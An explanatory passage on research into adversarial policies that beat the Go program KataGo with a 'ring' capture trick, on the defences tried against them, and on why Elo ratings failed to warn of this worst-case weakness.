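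If a program gains *g* rating points with every doubling of training, a setting that lowers its rating by *D* points delays a milestone by *D*/*g* doublings. With *g* = 200 and *D* = 1,040, the delay is 5.2 doublings. A program that passed its target on day 1 with the larger search would pass it on day 37 with the smaller one, provided it kept gaining 200 points per doubling.

### A novice that beats KataGo

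Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses by training an adversary, a program whose only aim was to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers trained it first against weak early checkpoints, then against stronger ones, and finally against KataGo with more and more search.

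The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, while the adversary was still ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained again.

The second adversary found a more serious weakness. It places a small group of stones that looks dead and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. A person who has played for a few months could often see the danger and save the stones. KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

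More search reduced the adversary's success but did not stop it:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million simulations, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion simulations on each of five positions where it had made its losing mistake, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

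The adversary is otherwise a poor player. In more than 2,300 games on a public server it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. GnuGo is stronger, at 10 to 11 kyu, yet its rating is 2,099 points below that of AlphaZero with 800 simulations. Under the Elo formula, that gap means GnuGo would win about one game in 177,000 against AlphaZero. A single rating per player cannot describe the adversary's results, because it beats a program stronger than that version of AlphaZero almost every time but loses to human amateurs.

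One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, SAI and the commercial program FineArt. The adversary itself, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Both rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat those programs in ordinary play.

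### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022 KataGo's developers set 0.08% of self-play games to start from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. The researchers then trained it further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Each defended program lost to newly trained adversaries:

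| Defence | KataGo's simulations | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with positions from newer attacks, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks used variations of the ring. Humans find the variations similar and about equally easy to stop, but training KataGo against one did not reliably help it against the next. At 512 simulations, the December 2023 network also lost 91% of its games to a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing.

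The original adversary won 2.5% of its games even against the transformer, which it had never played before. This is evidence against an explanation from KataGo's developer, who had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likelier cause, since a program that plays only itself may never have to correct a mistake that it never exploits.

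KataGo's public run switched to transformers in August 2026. The 2024 result is a reason to doubt that the switch alone removes the weakness, but it isn't conclusive. The earlier transformer needed 32,768 simulations to reach the level of the top humans, and Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper one might do better.

### Could a checkpoint's rating have given a warning?

Suppose that a rare kind of position decides a share *w* of a program's games. Its overall score *S* is then an average of its score in ordinary games, *s*₀, and its score in the rare ones, *s*₁:

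$$S = (1 - w)\,s_0 + w\,s_1$$

If a program misplays rare positions that arise in one game in 1,000 and loses all of those games instead of half, its score against an equal opponent falls from 50% to 49.95%. This lowers its rating by about a third of an Elo point, a drop that would take about four million games to detect. If both players have the same weakness, the effect disappears, because each is equally likely to suffer from it. KataGo's public ratings come from games among KataGo networks. An attacker, however, can steer nearly every game into the rare positions.

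A later checkpoint could be more vulnerable to an attack than an earlier one. The attack that beat the 2022 network worked much less well against a very early checkpoint, although that checkpoint was probably more than 3,000 points weaker, judging by the ratings on KataGo's project page. The Go expert on Wang's team doubts that the early checkpoint was better at detecting the danger. He thinks it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the ring.

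Simpler attacks, by contrast, became less effective with training and search. When KataGo played without search, a script that plays random moves around the edge of the board won every game against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, and 45% of its games as White against the 2022 network. With four or more simulations, both networks beat the script easily. A developer who tested only these simpler attacks would have concluded that training and a little search had solved the problem.

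The shape of the adversary's training curve also depends on whether it is plotted against training steps or compute. Its win rate against KataGo with search stayed low until nearly 500 million of its 545 million training steps, then rose sharply. The rise came much earlier in compute, because the last steps were against opponents that searched heavily and so used far more compute. After 750 GPU-days, a third of its total, the adversary was winning 65% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations.

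Before the adversary began to win, it lost to KataGo with 4,096 simulations by gradually smaller margins. A researcher who recorded only wins and losses would have missed this early sign.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

An Elo rating predicts a program's average results against the kind of opponents that produced the rating, not its worst-case results. Defenders of the ratings can therefore argue that they were sound, since the programs beat professionals in ordinary play before anyone knew of the ring attack and still beat those who don't use it.

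This reply is correct, but many people had reason to expect a player with a high rating in Go to have few large weaknesses, because each player tries to exploit the other's mistakes. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to attack. Professionals and enthusiasts had used it since 2019 and, as far as the researchers know, had not found the weakness.

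The defenders' point implies that a rating is useful for forecasting when future games will resemble past ones. A forecaster can extrapolate the rating with some confidence to predict whether the next KataGo network will beat a professional at a given search setting. But they can't extrapolate it to tasks that were rare in the rated games, such as reading a ladder or saving a ring, and would need to test each checkpoint on those tasks separately.

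The critics' point matters when an opponent can choose the situation. A forecaster then needs to know how much compute it takes to find a winning attack, and how that amount changes from one checkpoint to the next. Tseng and colleagues propose this amount as one definition of robustness, and by that measure the arms race made the network more robust. After 1,401 GPU-days, one new adversary won only 4% of its games against the defended network at 4,096 simulations. The original adversary won 65% of its games against the undefended network with about half as much compute.

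The compute used in a known attack is only an upper limit on what an attack requires, because an untried attack may need less. The last adversary from the arms race won 42% of its games against the network at 65,536 simulations. Another adversary had stopped improving against the same network, and an observer could have taken its 4% win rate as a sign that the network was nearly safe at high search.
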